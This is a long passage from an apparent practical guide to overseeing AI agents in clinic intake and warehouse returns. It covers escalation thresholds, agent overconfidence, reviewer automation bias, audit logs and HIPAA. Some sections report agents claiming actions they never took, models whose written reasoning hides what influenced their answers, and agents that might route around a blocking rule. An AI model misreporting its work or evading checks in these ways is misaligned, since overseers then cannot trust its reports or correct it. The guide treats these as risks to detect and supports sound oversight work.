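Programmers also have to update the rules whenever the policy changes. If the warehouse extends its return period to 60 days for Christmas, staff will read the memo, but the code will keep refusing refunds from day 31 until someone changes it. Customers will complain about refused refunds, but a broken recall check is more dangerous because it may go unnoticed. If the supplier of the recall list renames a column, the check may find no matches and let every drill through. Every morning, the warehouse can test for this by submitting a serial number it knows is under recall and confirming that the harness blocks it.

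Rules can also suit one model better than another. GPT-5.2 did worse on three of the airline tasks with rules that the researchers had chosen using the smaller model.

For illustration, if 20 rules each take two hours of review per quarter at $60 an hour, the review costs $9,600 a year. That is about 10 cents per return in a warehouse that processes 100,000 returns a year, and 96 cents in one that processes 10,000. The smaller warehouse may do better with a few rules against its most serious errors and more review by staff.

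Reviewers should spend part of their time reading a sample of blocked actions, which requires the harness to log them. Anyone who read five of the actions blocked by the airline's baggage rule would have seen the problem.

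## Deciding when a case goes to a person

When the harness blocks a refund or withholds an insurer's reply, someone still has to finish the return or the registration. Escalation means handing such a case, along with the evidence, to a person who can decide it. An organisation has to choose which cases to escalate, employ enough people to handle them, and check whether those people catch the agent's mistakes.

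### What should trigger an escalation

A fixed rule sends every case of a certain kind to a person, however confident the agent is. A clinic might escalate any mention of chest pain, and a warehouse any product with a lithium battery. Such rules suit cases where an error could injure someone, because they don't depend on the agent judging its own accuracy and staff can test them with a few examples. But they send many harmless cases to staff, since most batteries are sound. The chest-pain rule should alert a clinician at once instead of adding the patient to a queue, and it has to recognise "my chest feels tight" as well as "chest pain".

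Rules work best when people can't simply dismiss them. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied software at a Shanghai hospital that compared about 2.6 million prescriptions with fixed rules and flagged 123,914. A reminder that the doctor could ignore stopped 1% of the prescriptions it flagged. A warning that required a revision or a written reason stopped 54%, and a block that required a revision stopped 97%. The hospital probably reserved blocks for the clearest errors, which would explain part of the difference.

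A rule flags only the problems its author thought of. Before April 2024, the same software flagged two to four wrong doses of a nasal spray each month. After pharmacists rewrote the rule for children's doses, it flagged 3,022 in May.

A failed check is good evidence that something is wrong with that case, and it shows the reviewer where to look. If the membership number in the clinic's record differs from the one in the insurer's reply, the reviewer can start with the patient's card. But checks cover only the errors someone wrote them for, and they can create a lot of work, as SilentGuard's many unanswered tasks show.

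The agent's own uncertainty is the only trigger that might catch a case nobody foresaw, such as a patient who hands over two insurance cards in different names. Vendors already use this trigger. ERP Today's *AWS Is Giving SAP Agents a Rulebook for ERP Exceptions* describes a framework in which agents can eventually resolve lower-risk accounting exceptions alone when their confidence is high. Relying on confidence works only if agents are less confident when they are wrong, so a buyer should ask how many high-confidence cases turned out to be mistakes.

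### When a review is worth its cost

For errors that have a price, the organisation can calculate how much risk justifies a review. Let p_a be the probability that the agent gets the case wrong and p_r the probability that the result is still wrong after a person has handled it. C is the cost of the error, and R is the cost of the review, including delay. Without a review, the expected loss is p_a × C. With one, it is p_r × C + R. The review is therefore worth its cost when

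(p_a − p_r) × C > R, or equivalently p_a > p_r + R ÷ C.

Suppose a review costs $2 and the reviewer errs 0.5% of the time (illustrative figures). If an error costs $40, the review costs 5% of that amount. Adding the reviewer's 0.5% error rate gives a threshold of 5.5%, and a case should go to a person if the agent's risk of error is above it. If an error costs $5,000, the review costs 0.04% of that amount, and the threshold falls to 0.54%.

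The reviewer's error rate makes up almost all of the 0.54% threshold. If the reviewer erred 2% of the time, the threshold would be 2.04%, and reviewing a case with a 1% risk of error would do more harm than good even if the review were free. The reviewer's error rate must also be measured on escalated cases, which are usually harder than average.

The formula requires an estimate of p_a for each case, but a few tests can't show whether a risk is 0.3% or 0.6%. This is another reason to use limits and fixed rules for errors that could injure someone.

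*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar threshold for a small language model that hands work to a stronger one and updates its estimate of success as it goes. The paper proves a bound on the method's losses that depends on the accuracy of those estimates. In its simulations, the method failed when the estimates were poor.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's confidence can be accurate in two different ways, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure separately. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. When a well-calibrated agent reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort the cases into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

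Expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group) × |success rate − average confidence|

Discrimination is an agent's ability to tell its successes from its failures. To measure it, researchers pair every success with every failure and calculate the percentage of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect.

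Suppose an agent registers 96% of patients correctly and reports 96% confidence every time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't use it to find the 4% of cases that are wrong. Another agent might report 60% confidence for every correct case and 50% for every wrong one. A clinic could find all of this agent's errors by reviewing the cases marked 50%, even though its confidence is badly calibrated.

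An organisation can correct poor calibration using its own records. If cases marked 90% turn out right 70% of the time, code can replace 90% with 70%. This doesn't improve discrimination, because the cases stay ranked in the same order.

Discrimination determines how much an organisation gains by letting the agent finish only the cases it is most confident about. Coverage is the share of cases the agent finishes, and a risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among those cases at each level of coverage. The table uses illustrative figures to give four points on two such curves for a clinic with 2,000 intakes a day. If the agent finished all of them, it would get 80 wrong.

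| Coverage | Errors among finished cases if confidence is informative | Errors among finished cases if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 (4.0%) | 80 (4.0%) |
| 95% | 44 (2.3%) | 76 (4.0%) |
| 88% | 20 (1.1%) | 70 (4.0%) |
| 70% | 7 (0.5%) | 56 (4.0%) |

Even when the agent's confidence helps predict its errors, the benefit of sending more cases to staff shrinks as coverage falls. Lowering coverage from 100% to 95% sends staff 100 cases, 36 of which contain errors. Lowering it from 88% to 70% sends another 360, of which only 13 contain errors. At $2 each, those 360 reviews cost $720, while the errors they find would cost $520 at $40 each. The extra reviews would save money if the errors were more expensive, so the clinic needs a separate curve for each severity class.

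### How well agents know when they will fail

Agents are far too confident on difficult tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks and then estimate the chance that each of their own solutions was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average but succeeded on 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and succeeded on 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and succeeded on 27%. The estimates were barely better than chance at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, with discrimination between 51% and 58%.

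Estimates that the models made before starting work discriminated slightly better, at 53% to 64%, despite being based on less information. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished, plausible-looking solution may raise the model's confidence.

Instructing the models to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence, at about twice the cost per case. Claude's calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.24 and GPT's from 0.42 to 0.30. The prompt lowered GPT's confidence about equally for right and wrong solutions, so it did not help tell them apart. A statistical correction of the original estimates would have reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01.

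Models were also overconfident in other tests. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models overestimated their chances of success by 13 to 41 percentage points before starting computer-terminal tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.24 to 0.66 for GPT-5.1 across five benchmarks. When agents had to report their uncertainty in more detail, average task success fell from 28.6% to 27.0%.

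Customer service looks more promising. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, the customer-service test, but not on GAIA, a set of general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. Processing a return is more like the tasks in τ-bench than those in GAIA. But the τ-bench result comes from only 26 tasks, so a warehouse would need to confirm it on its own returns.

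Training can help too. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a small model that researchers rewarded for stating confidence that matched its results. It learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. A clinic could use this to send difficult types of registration to staff from the start, but it wouldn't catch the occasional slip in a type that the agent usually gets right.

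An organisation should first measure, on its own cases, how well the agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Until then, it should use confidence only to send extra cases to a person, not to exempt cases that its rules already send. If the rules send every battery to a person, for example, the agent should still do so when it is 99% sure how to handle one.

### Whether agents ask for help

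Recognising missing information is a different skill from estimating the chance of success. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents recognise such gaps by removing or obscuring essential information in 300 software and database tasks. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining quick, much as the intake SOP leaves out the cutoff for lifestyle risk. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about real gaps. The results for the 150 database tasks were as follows.

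| Model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Share of gaps it asked about | Share of its questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

A model succeeds if at least one of its three attempts is correct. On the software tasks, no model succeeded more than 9.4% of the time when it had to ask. The test is deliberately severe, because each task has three to five gaps and an agent that misses one almost always fails. Most real registrations have no gap. But the share of gaps missed doesn't depend on how the tasks are scored, and even the best model missed nearly four in ten.

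An intake agent needs a way to stop and ask questions partway through a case, for example after the insurer's reply reveals a second policy. Asking all its questions at the start would not be enough. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task description but not explore the database, it asked about only 11% of the gaps.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That suggests some ability to detect difficulty, though Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Newer models may ask better questions, but a clinic still shouldn't rely on the agent to notice a gap the clinic already knows about, such as the missing cutoff.

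### Staffing the queue

Suppose a group of clinics registers 2,000 patients a day, the agent escalates 12% of them, and a person takes six minutes to review each case. That is 240 cases, or 24 staff-hours, a day. At $20 an hour, each review costs the $2 used above. Three reviewers on ten-hour shifts provide 30 hours, six more than needed, but a change in these figures could use up that margin. The table ignores breaks, and all its figures are illustrative.

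| Situation | Cases for review | Hours needed | Hours available | Cases left at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 240 | 24 | 30 | 0 |
| One reviewer absent | 240 | 24 | 20 | 40 |
| Intakes double | 480 | 48 | 30 | 180 |
| Intakes double and one reviewer is absent | 480 | 48 | 20 | 280 |
| A faulty insurer's portal pushes escalations to 40% | 800 | 80 | 30 | 500 |

The fifth situation is easy to overlook when planning because the number of patients hasn't changed. A 12% rate may also be optimistic. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, where people took over from an agent in 65% of the 11,069 customer chats it had started. Alibaba had already chosen those chats as suitable for the agent.

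The queue may never form, because reviewers under pressure work faster. With 480 cases and 30 hours, they can clear everything by spending three minutes and 45 seconds on each, and the day's figures will look good. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and warns that it can develop unnoticed long before any particular failure gets past the reviewers. The clinics should therefore track minutes per case as well as queue length.

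It is better to decide in advance what happens when reviewers can't keep up. The harness can stop giving the agent new intakes once, say, 60 cases are waiting, and the front desk can register patients by hand. The cost formula helps choose which reviews to drop. If a long queue raises the cost of a review from $2 to $5, the threshold rises from 5.5% to 13% for a $40 error, but only from 0.54% to 0.6% for a $5,000 error. Reviews for low-cost errors should be dropped first, and reviews that protect patients should continue.

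Someone also has to decide what happens when no reviewer answers. At the Shanghai hospital, a prescription with a documented reason went ahead if the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds. Pharmacists missed that limit in 295 of the 1,384 cases that reached them, and 221 of those 295 prescriptions went ahead. A short limit may make sense where patients are waiting for medicine. For restocking a drill or merging two patient records, the default should be to wait for an answer. Urgent treatment should never have to wait for registration to finish.

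### What reviewers miss

Having a person in the loop reduces errors only to the extent that the errors reach that person and the person catches them. If E is the number of errors the agent makes, s the share that it escalates and h the share of those that the reviewer catches, then

Errors left = E × (1 − s × h)

In the earlier example at 88% coverage, the agent makes 80 errors and escalates 60 of them, so s, the share of errors escalated, is 75%. Including the 20 errors that were never escalated, 26 remain if reviewers catch 90% of the escalated ones, and 50 remain if they catch half. Studies of people checking automated advice suggest that catching only half is realistic in some settings.

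Hospitals have long used software that warns prescribers about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts on average. Expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, so a high override rate doesn't prove that prescribers are careless.

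When people override alerts, the problem is often the alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software rated very severe. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused nearly half the alerts, so refining the rule for that pair could have removed thousands of interruptions.

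Frequent false alarms lead to alert fatigue. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and then overlook the ones that matter. An agent whose confidence poorly separates its errors from its correct answers would create the same problem at intake. If its confidence is informative, 60 of the 240 cases it escalates contain errors. If not, only ten do, so a reviewer who approves everything will be right 23 times out of 24.

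Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, can affect experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A real product with that error rate would probably lose its users' trust.

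*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan summarised by NEJM Clinician, tested whether training in AI protects doctors from following its wrong advice. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose to consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The newsletter AI-Rx reports average scores of 73.3% with the errors and 84.9% without.

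People who supervise agents make similar mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement, and participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. In the first round, they caught and fixed 28% of these defects. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether they are catching errors.

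Some evidence is more favourable to human review. *For the record*, a review of dictation and note-taking software, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the false entry, but the least experienced one left it in. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, physicians who received a chatbot's report don't appear to have copied it, because their notes were statistically indistinguishable from those of physicians who hadn't received one. The reports contained no planted errors, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have caught one.

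The clinicians correcting notes also knew something about the patient independently of the draft. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary doesn't, so if the summary leaves out the allergy, the reviewer can read it carefully and still approve it.

### Conditions that make a review useful

A useful review takes time. In the coding study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to the work that follows finding a defect. A clinic that allows six minutes per case should still time a careful reviewer to see whether they can open the insurer's reply, compare it with the card and call the patient within that limit.

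Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the agent. At intake, this could be a photograph of the insurance card, the insurer's original reply or the patient's own answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before making their own. The screen can therefore show the evidence first and the agent's recommendation only after the reviewer has entered a decision.

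The agent's explanation can't replace that evidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is hard to check, which is a good reason to put the card and the insurer's reply on the same screen.

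A second opinion on the particular case may help. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in using AI worked on six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average of three other models. That group scored significantly higher, though the trial can't separate the effects of the two additions. In our procedures, a failed check could serve as the red light.

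Reviewers can't prevent an error if someone else can overrule them too easily. When pharmacists at the Shanghai hospital rejected a prescription, the doctor could overrule them by recording a reason. Doctors did so 60 times, and 58 of those prescriptions went out. Some of the doctors were probably right. But a warehouse employee who fails a battery should be able to keep the drill off the shelf without the shift manager's agreement, and a refusal shouldn't count against the employee's hourly total.

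A reviewer's subject knowledge matters more than familiarity with AI. In the coding study, beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small, but the results suggest that experienced intake clerks would make better reviewers than people hired for their skill with chatbots.

Finally, reviewers need to learn what they missed. After the first round, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects that participants resolved rose from 28% to 51%. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The effect of reminders may also fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came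 in between.

Reviewers rarely hear about the errors they miss in normal work, so the organisation has to plant known errors. The clinics could add six false cases a day to the 240 real ones, such as a record with two digits of the membership number swapped. The harness must mark these cases so that approving one never changes a real record, and staff should know about the practice. After 20 working days, each of three reviewers would have seen about 40 false cases. That would be enough to easily distinguish someone who catches 36 from someone who catches 20, and it would give the clinics a measured value for h.

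Planted errors measure only what happens to cases that reach a reviewer. To find mistakes in cases the agent completed with confidence, staff also have to check a random sample of ordinary cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates two approaches for the US food-assistance programme: reviewing only the cases AI flags, and adding ordinary review of unflagged cases. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, the first approach brought 17 jurisdictions to the target and the second brought 25. With perfect flagging, the numbers were 21 and 27, so the second approach depended less on how well the AI flagged errors.

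### What to hand over, and when

Alibaba's experiment suggests that the timing of a handoff affects how well a person can resolve a case. When its monitoring software escalated a chat because the problem was beyond the agent's abilities, customers' ratings and repeat contacts were about the same as in similar chats that people handled throughout, although the chats took 19.1% longer. When the software escalated because the customer was frustrated, chats took 40.8% longer, ratings fell by 0.93 points out of five, and repeat contacts rose by six percentage points. These escalations came later in the conversation, and the employees who took over wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions.

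Part of this gap may exist because frustrated customers had harder problems, a difference that Wang and colleagues could have missed even though they matched the chats on 12 characteristics. When employees stepped in on their own initiative, which they usually did earlier, ratings fell by 0.52 points. This is a reason to hand a return to a person after two failed attempts instead of three when a customer is waiting.

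The person taking over needs five pieces of information. In this example, the registration has stopped because a number didn't match, and the return has stopped because the weight was low.

| Information | Patient intake | Warehouse return |
|---|---|---|
| What the person asked for | Registration for a visit on 7 December | A refund of £80 for a drill |
| What the agent found | The insurer confirms cover for a number ending in 4471, but the clinic's record ends in 4417 | The order matches and today's recall list has no match, but the parcel weighs 2.1 kg instead of 2.4 kg |
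| What is in doubt | Is the number a typing error, or does the record belong to another patient with the same name? | Is the original battery in the box? |
| What the agent has already changed | Nothing in the health record | It wrote grade B, and a refund request timed out and may still go through |
| What the agent has told the patient or customer | That registration is in progress | That the refund will arrive within five days |

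The fourth row prevents duplicate work and payments. An employee who doesn't know about the timed-out refund may send another £80 by hand, which the idempotency key won't block. The fifth row matters because the customer may already be relying on a promise from the agent. If the battery is missing, the employee has to decide the case and also correct what the agent said about the refund.

The harness should fill in the findings, changes and messages from its own log, since agents sometimes report actions they never took. It should also list any step the agent skipped, because omissions are especially hard to spot in a tidy summary. The doubt should be written as a question the reviewer can answer, with the evidence attached. With a vague request such as "Please review this return", the employee has to either repeat the whole procedure or approve it unread.

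A person reviewing a case sometimes needs more than an "approve" button. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. With user confirmation, a person approves or rejects a proposed action. With return of control, the person can change the details or add information before anything happens. Confirmation is enough for a refund of the right amount to the right card. The employee who finds a cheaper battery in the box needs return of control to change the grade, stop the refund if it hasn't gone through and write to the customer.

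## Keeping a record that can be audited

The log that the harness uses to fill in a handover note becomes useful again when someone complains months later. By then, the employee who took the case may have left and the vendor may have replaced the model. Running the case again won't show what happened, because the agent may act differently and the insurer's data will have changed. An audit trail therefore has to let someone who wasn't there establish what the agent saw, did and said, which version of the procedure applied, and who could have stopped the agent.

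Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, divide this test into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They also show that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If a clinic requires a clinician's approval for every change to an allergy, but its log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether any change followed the rule, however many entries the log has. It makes sense to start with the rules and work out which fields an auditor would need to check each one.

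### What to record

The harness should write the log, because every request and reply passes through it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the harness also assembles the text the model receives and shortens the history of long tasks. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the harness later replaces that part of the conversation with a summary that omits the allergy, the model no longer has the information. An auditor who sees only the full conversation would wrongly conclude that the model ignored the allergy. The log should therefore contain the text the model received at each step, or enough to rebuild it.

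For patient intake, the main fields might look like this (the values are invented).

| What to record | Example | What an auditor could not settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Registration 88213, 09:14:05 | Which patient and visit the entry belongs to |
| Model, prompt and harness versions | Exact model version, prompt 14, harness rules 11 | Whether an update caused the error |
| Procedure version | Intake SOP, version 6 | Which instructions applied that day |
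| Tool request and raw response | The query for the number ending in 4471, and the insurer's full reply | Whether the tool or the agent was wrong |
| Checks and their results | Membership numbers match: failed | Whether a safeguard failed or never ran |
| Value before and after each write | 4417 before, 4471 after | What to restore |
| Messages sent | "Your insurance is valid" | What the patient relied on |
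| Escalations | Sent to the front desk 09:16, opened 09:31 | Whether anyone had a chance to step in |
| Approvals and the approver's identity | Employee 207 approved the new number after seeing the card | Who decided, and on what evidence |

Many logging tools record only tool calls, so an agent's messages are easy to leave out. According to Cao and colleagues, such a log can show that an agent used the right tools in the right order, but not whether it gave people accurate information. Three of their four consistency checks need the agent's messages.

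The log should also include blocked and repeated attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a rule blocks an agent's first draft of an email to a customer, and the agent sends a second draft after a person approves it. If the log shows only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or found a way around them. A missing entry is also ambiguous, because the step may not have run or it may have run without being logged. The harness can remove most of this doubt by marking the start and end of each step and writing "not run" for every check it skips.

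Logs often contain the least detail about what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, finds that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Better proof would name a reviewer, list the decisions that person may make and the events that require their involvement, and record what happened when the agent misbehaved.

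The agent also needs its own identity. ERP Today describes an AWS framework for accounting agents in which the agent works through a service account. When a person steps in, the system passes that person's verified identity to the accounting software. If the agent used a clerk's login instead, nobody could later tell which of them had approved a refund.

### Tracing one wrong refund

Suppose a customer buys two identical drills for £80 each, one on 2 July and the other on 27 August. On 14 September the warehouse receives the older one, 74 days after purchase. The return period is 30 days, but the agent refunds it anyway. In December an auditor opens the log, which is invented and shortened here.

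| Entry | Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Case opened | Return 20431; employee 118 scanned serial number 3306; prompt 14, procedure 6, harness rules 11 |
| 2 | 10:02:14 | Tool request | Find order: customer 5520, product "drill", serial_no "3306" |
| 3 | 10:02:15 | Raw response | Status 200; order 7719, 27 August, £80, serial number 8841 |
| 4 | 10:02:18 | Check | Order contains the scanned serial number: not completed, timed out; rules 11 allow the refund to continue |
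| 5 | 10:02:18 | Check | Within 30 days: passed (18 days) |
| 6 | 10:02:18 | Check | No earlier refund, and amount no more than price paid: passed |
| 7 | 10:02:19 | Write | Refund on order 7719: £0 before, £80 after |
| 8 | 10:02:21 | Message | "Your drill arrived within the return period. We have refunded £80." |
| 9 | 10:02:22 | Case closed | No escalation; no approval needed below £100; supervisor 044 on duty, able to stop the agent |

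The auditor starts with the refund in entry 7 and works backwards. The refund went to order 7719, which came from the response in entry 3. The agent had asked for serial number 3306, but the order system returned an order for 8841. The error therefore arose in step 2 of the procedure, matching the item to an order, although the money was not sent until step 6. According to entry 4, nothing stopped the refund because the check that compares serial numbers timed out and the harness rules allowed refunds to continue after a timeout.

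If the auditor repeats the request in a test system, they may find that the order system expects "serial" and silently ignores "serial_no". The warehouse can then correct the field name and make the harness hold any refund whose checks haven't finished. It can also search the log for every other refund that followed a timeout under version 11 of the rules, which is possible only because the log records the version.

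If the harness had recorded only "order found, 27 August" in entry 3, the drill would appear to be 18 days old and the refund would look correct. Entry 8 affects what the warehouse does next, because it shows that the agent told the customer in writing that the drill qualified. Asking for the money back may now lose goodwill worth more than £80.

Nine entries are easy to read, but a difficult registration could produce hundreds. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) observe in *LEDGER* that reviewers who are shown every event must still work out which ones mattered for a particular conclusion. Their software links each claim an agent makes to the actions and files that support it. A simpler version would add a "relies on" field to each entry, which the harness would fill in where it can match values. Entry 7 would point to entry 3, because the order number first appears there.

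Automatic diagnosis cannot replace a clear log. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that, on a benchmark of failures involving several agents, the best of three early methods found the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases. Later methods may do better, and a single agent following an SOP is probably easier to diagnose, but a warehouse should still expect a person to trace failures.

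### Protecting the log from changes

An employee who made a serious mistake, or a vendor facing a claim for damages, may have reason to change the log. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can alter entries unnoticed. The second is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones. The third adds hash chaining, and the fourth adds digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the log without trusting the system that produced it.

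A hash function turns any text into a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also covers the code of the entry before it:

hash of entry 7 = H(content of entry 7 + hash of entry 6)

If someone later changes £80 to £8 in entry 7, the entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one used in entry 8. To hide the change, that person would have to recalculate every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log can do that, or can remove the last few entries, leaving a shorter but valid chain. The remedy is to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere that person can't reach. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for this, but a warehouse could send the hash to its outside accountants every evening.

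Separate access rights matter as much as the mathematics that makes a log tamper-evident. The harness should be able to add entries but not edit or delete them. The people who maintain the agent shouldn't also administer its log, and auditors need only read access. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds. But buyers shouldn't assume a product includes these protections, since only two of the existing approaches the researchers surveyed had any.

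An unaltered log can still contain false information. Suppose the employee in our example had scanned the box of the newer drill by mistake. Entry 1 would show 8841, every check would pass, and the hash chain would show no changes. Only evidence from outside the log, such as a photograph of the serial plate, would reveal the error.

A hash chain also can't reveal an action that the harness never recorded. For refunds, the warehouse can compare the log with the payment company's statement. If the statement lists 151 refunds on a day when the log has 150, one refund went out without a record, and someone should find out how.

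### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and AWS's framework stores this text along with tool calls and human decisions. The text can omit what actually influenced a model's decision, so an auditor can't rely on it alone to explain that decision.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the reasoning presented the answer as though the model had reached it some other way. Both models date from early 2025, so the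 percentages don't describe current ones. The hints were also artificial, and a model may be more open about an ordinary order lookup. Still, an auditor reading a single case can't tell whether the reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer.

A returns agent's reasoning could omit something that influenced its decision. For example, a customer might write "bought last month" on the form, and the agent might accept the return because of that remark but mention only the order date in its reasoning. An auditor could detect the remark's influence only by running many similar cases with and without it.

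Experiments in 2026 by Cao and colleagues and by Li showed that models are also unreliable about simpler facts, such as whether an action happened once, twice or not at all. The harness log doesn't have this weakness because it records the tool call itself rather than the model's description of it.

Audit findings should therefore rest on calls, responses and changes to data. In the drill case, entries 3, 4 and 7 are enough to establish the error without the model's reasoning. The reasoning can still be a useful lead. If it included "the serial number differs, but the customer has only one drill", the auditor would know to check where that belief came from. A warehouse that keeps this reasoning should label it as the model's own account and check whether the vendor supplies the full text or only a summary.

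### What the law requires

For American clinics, the main rule is the HIPAA Security Rule, which covers most healthcare providers and insurers, and companies that handle patient data for them. In the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding electronic health information. It doesn't list fields, so it would be hard to argue that it requires everything in the table above. But the word "examine" means storing a log nobody reads is not enough. Each user needs a unique identifier, and the access rule covers "software programs" as well as people, which is another reason to give an agent its own account.

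The same section sets no retention period for logs. Another section, § 164.316, requires organisations to keep the documentation it specifies for six years, but does not mention system logs by name. A clinic should take legal advice before deleting logs less than six years old.

Stricter HIPAA security rules, which the US health department published in January 2025, are still only a proposal. The department has moved the planned final version from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The EHR Association, a trade group for makers of health-record software, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the proposal would require encryption to follow "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. Clinics may see headlines about a final HIPAA rule from November, but that rule concerns changes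 to the separate Privacy Rule on the coordination of care and patients' rights to their information (Alder, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*, 2026).

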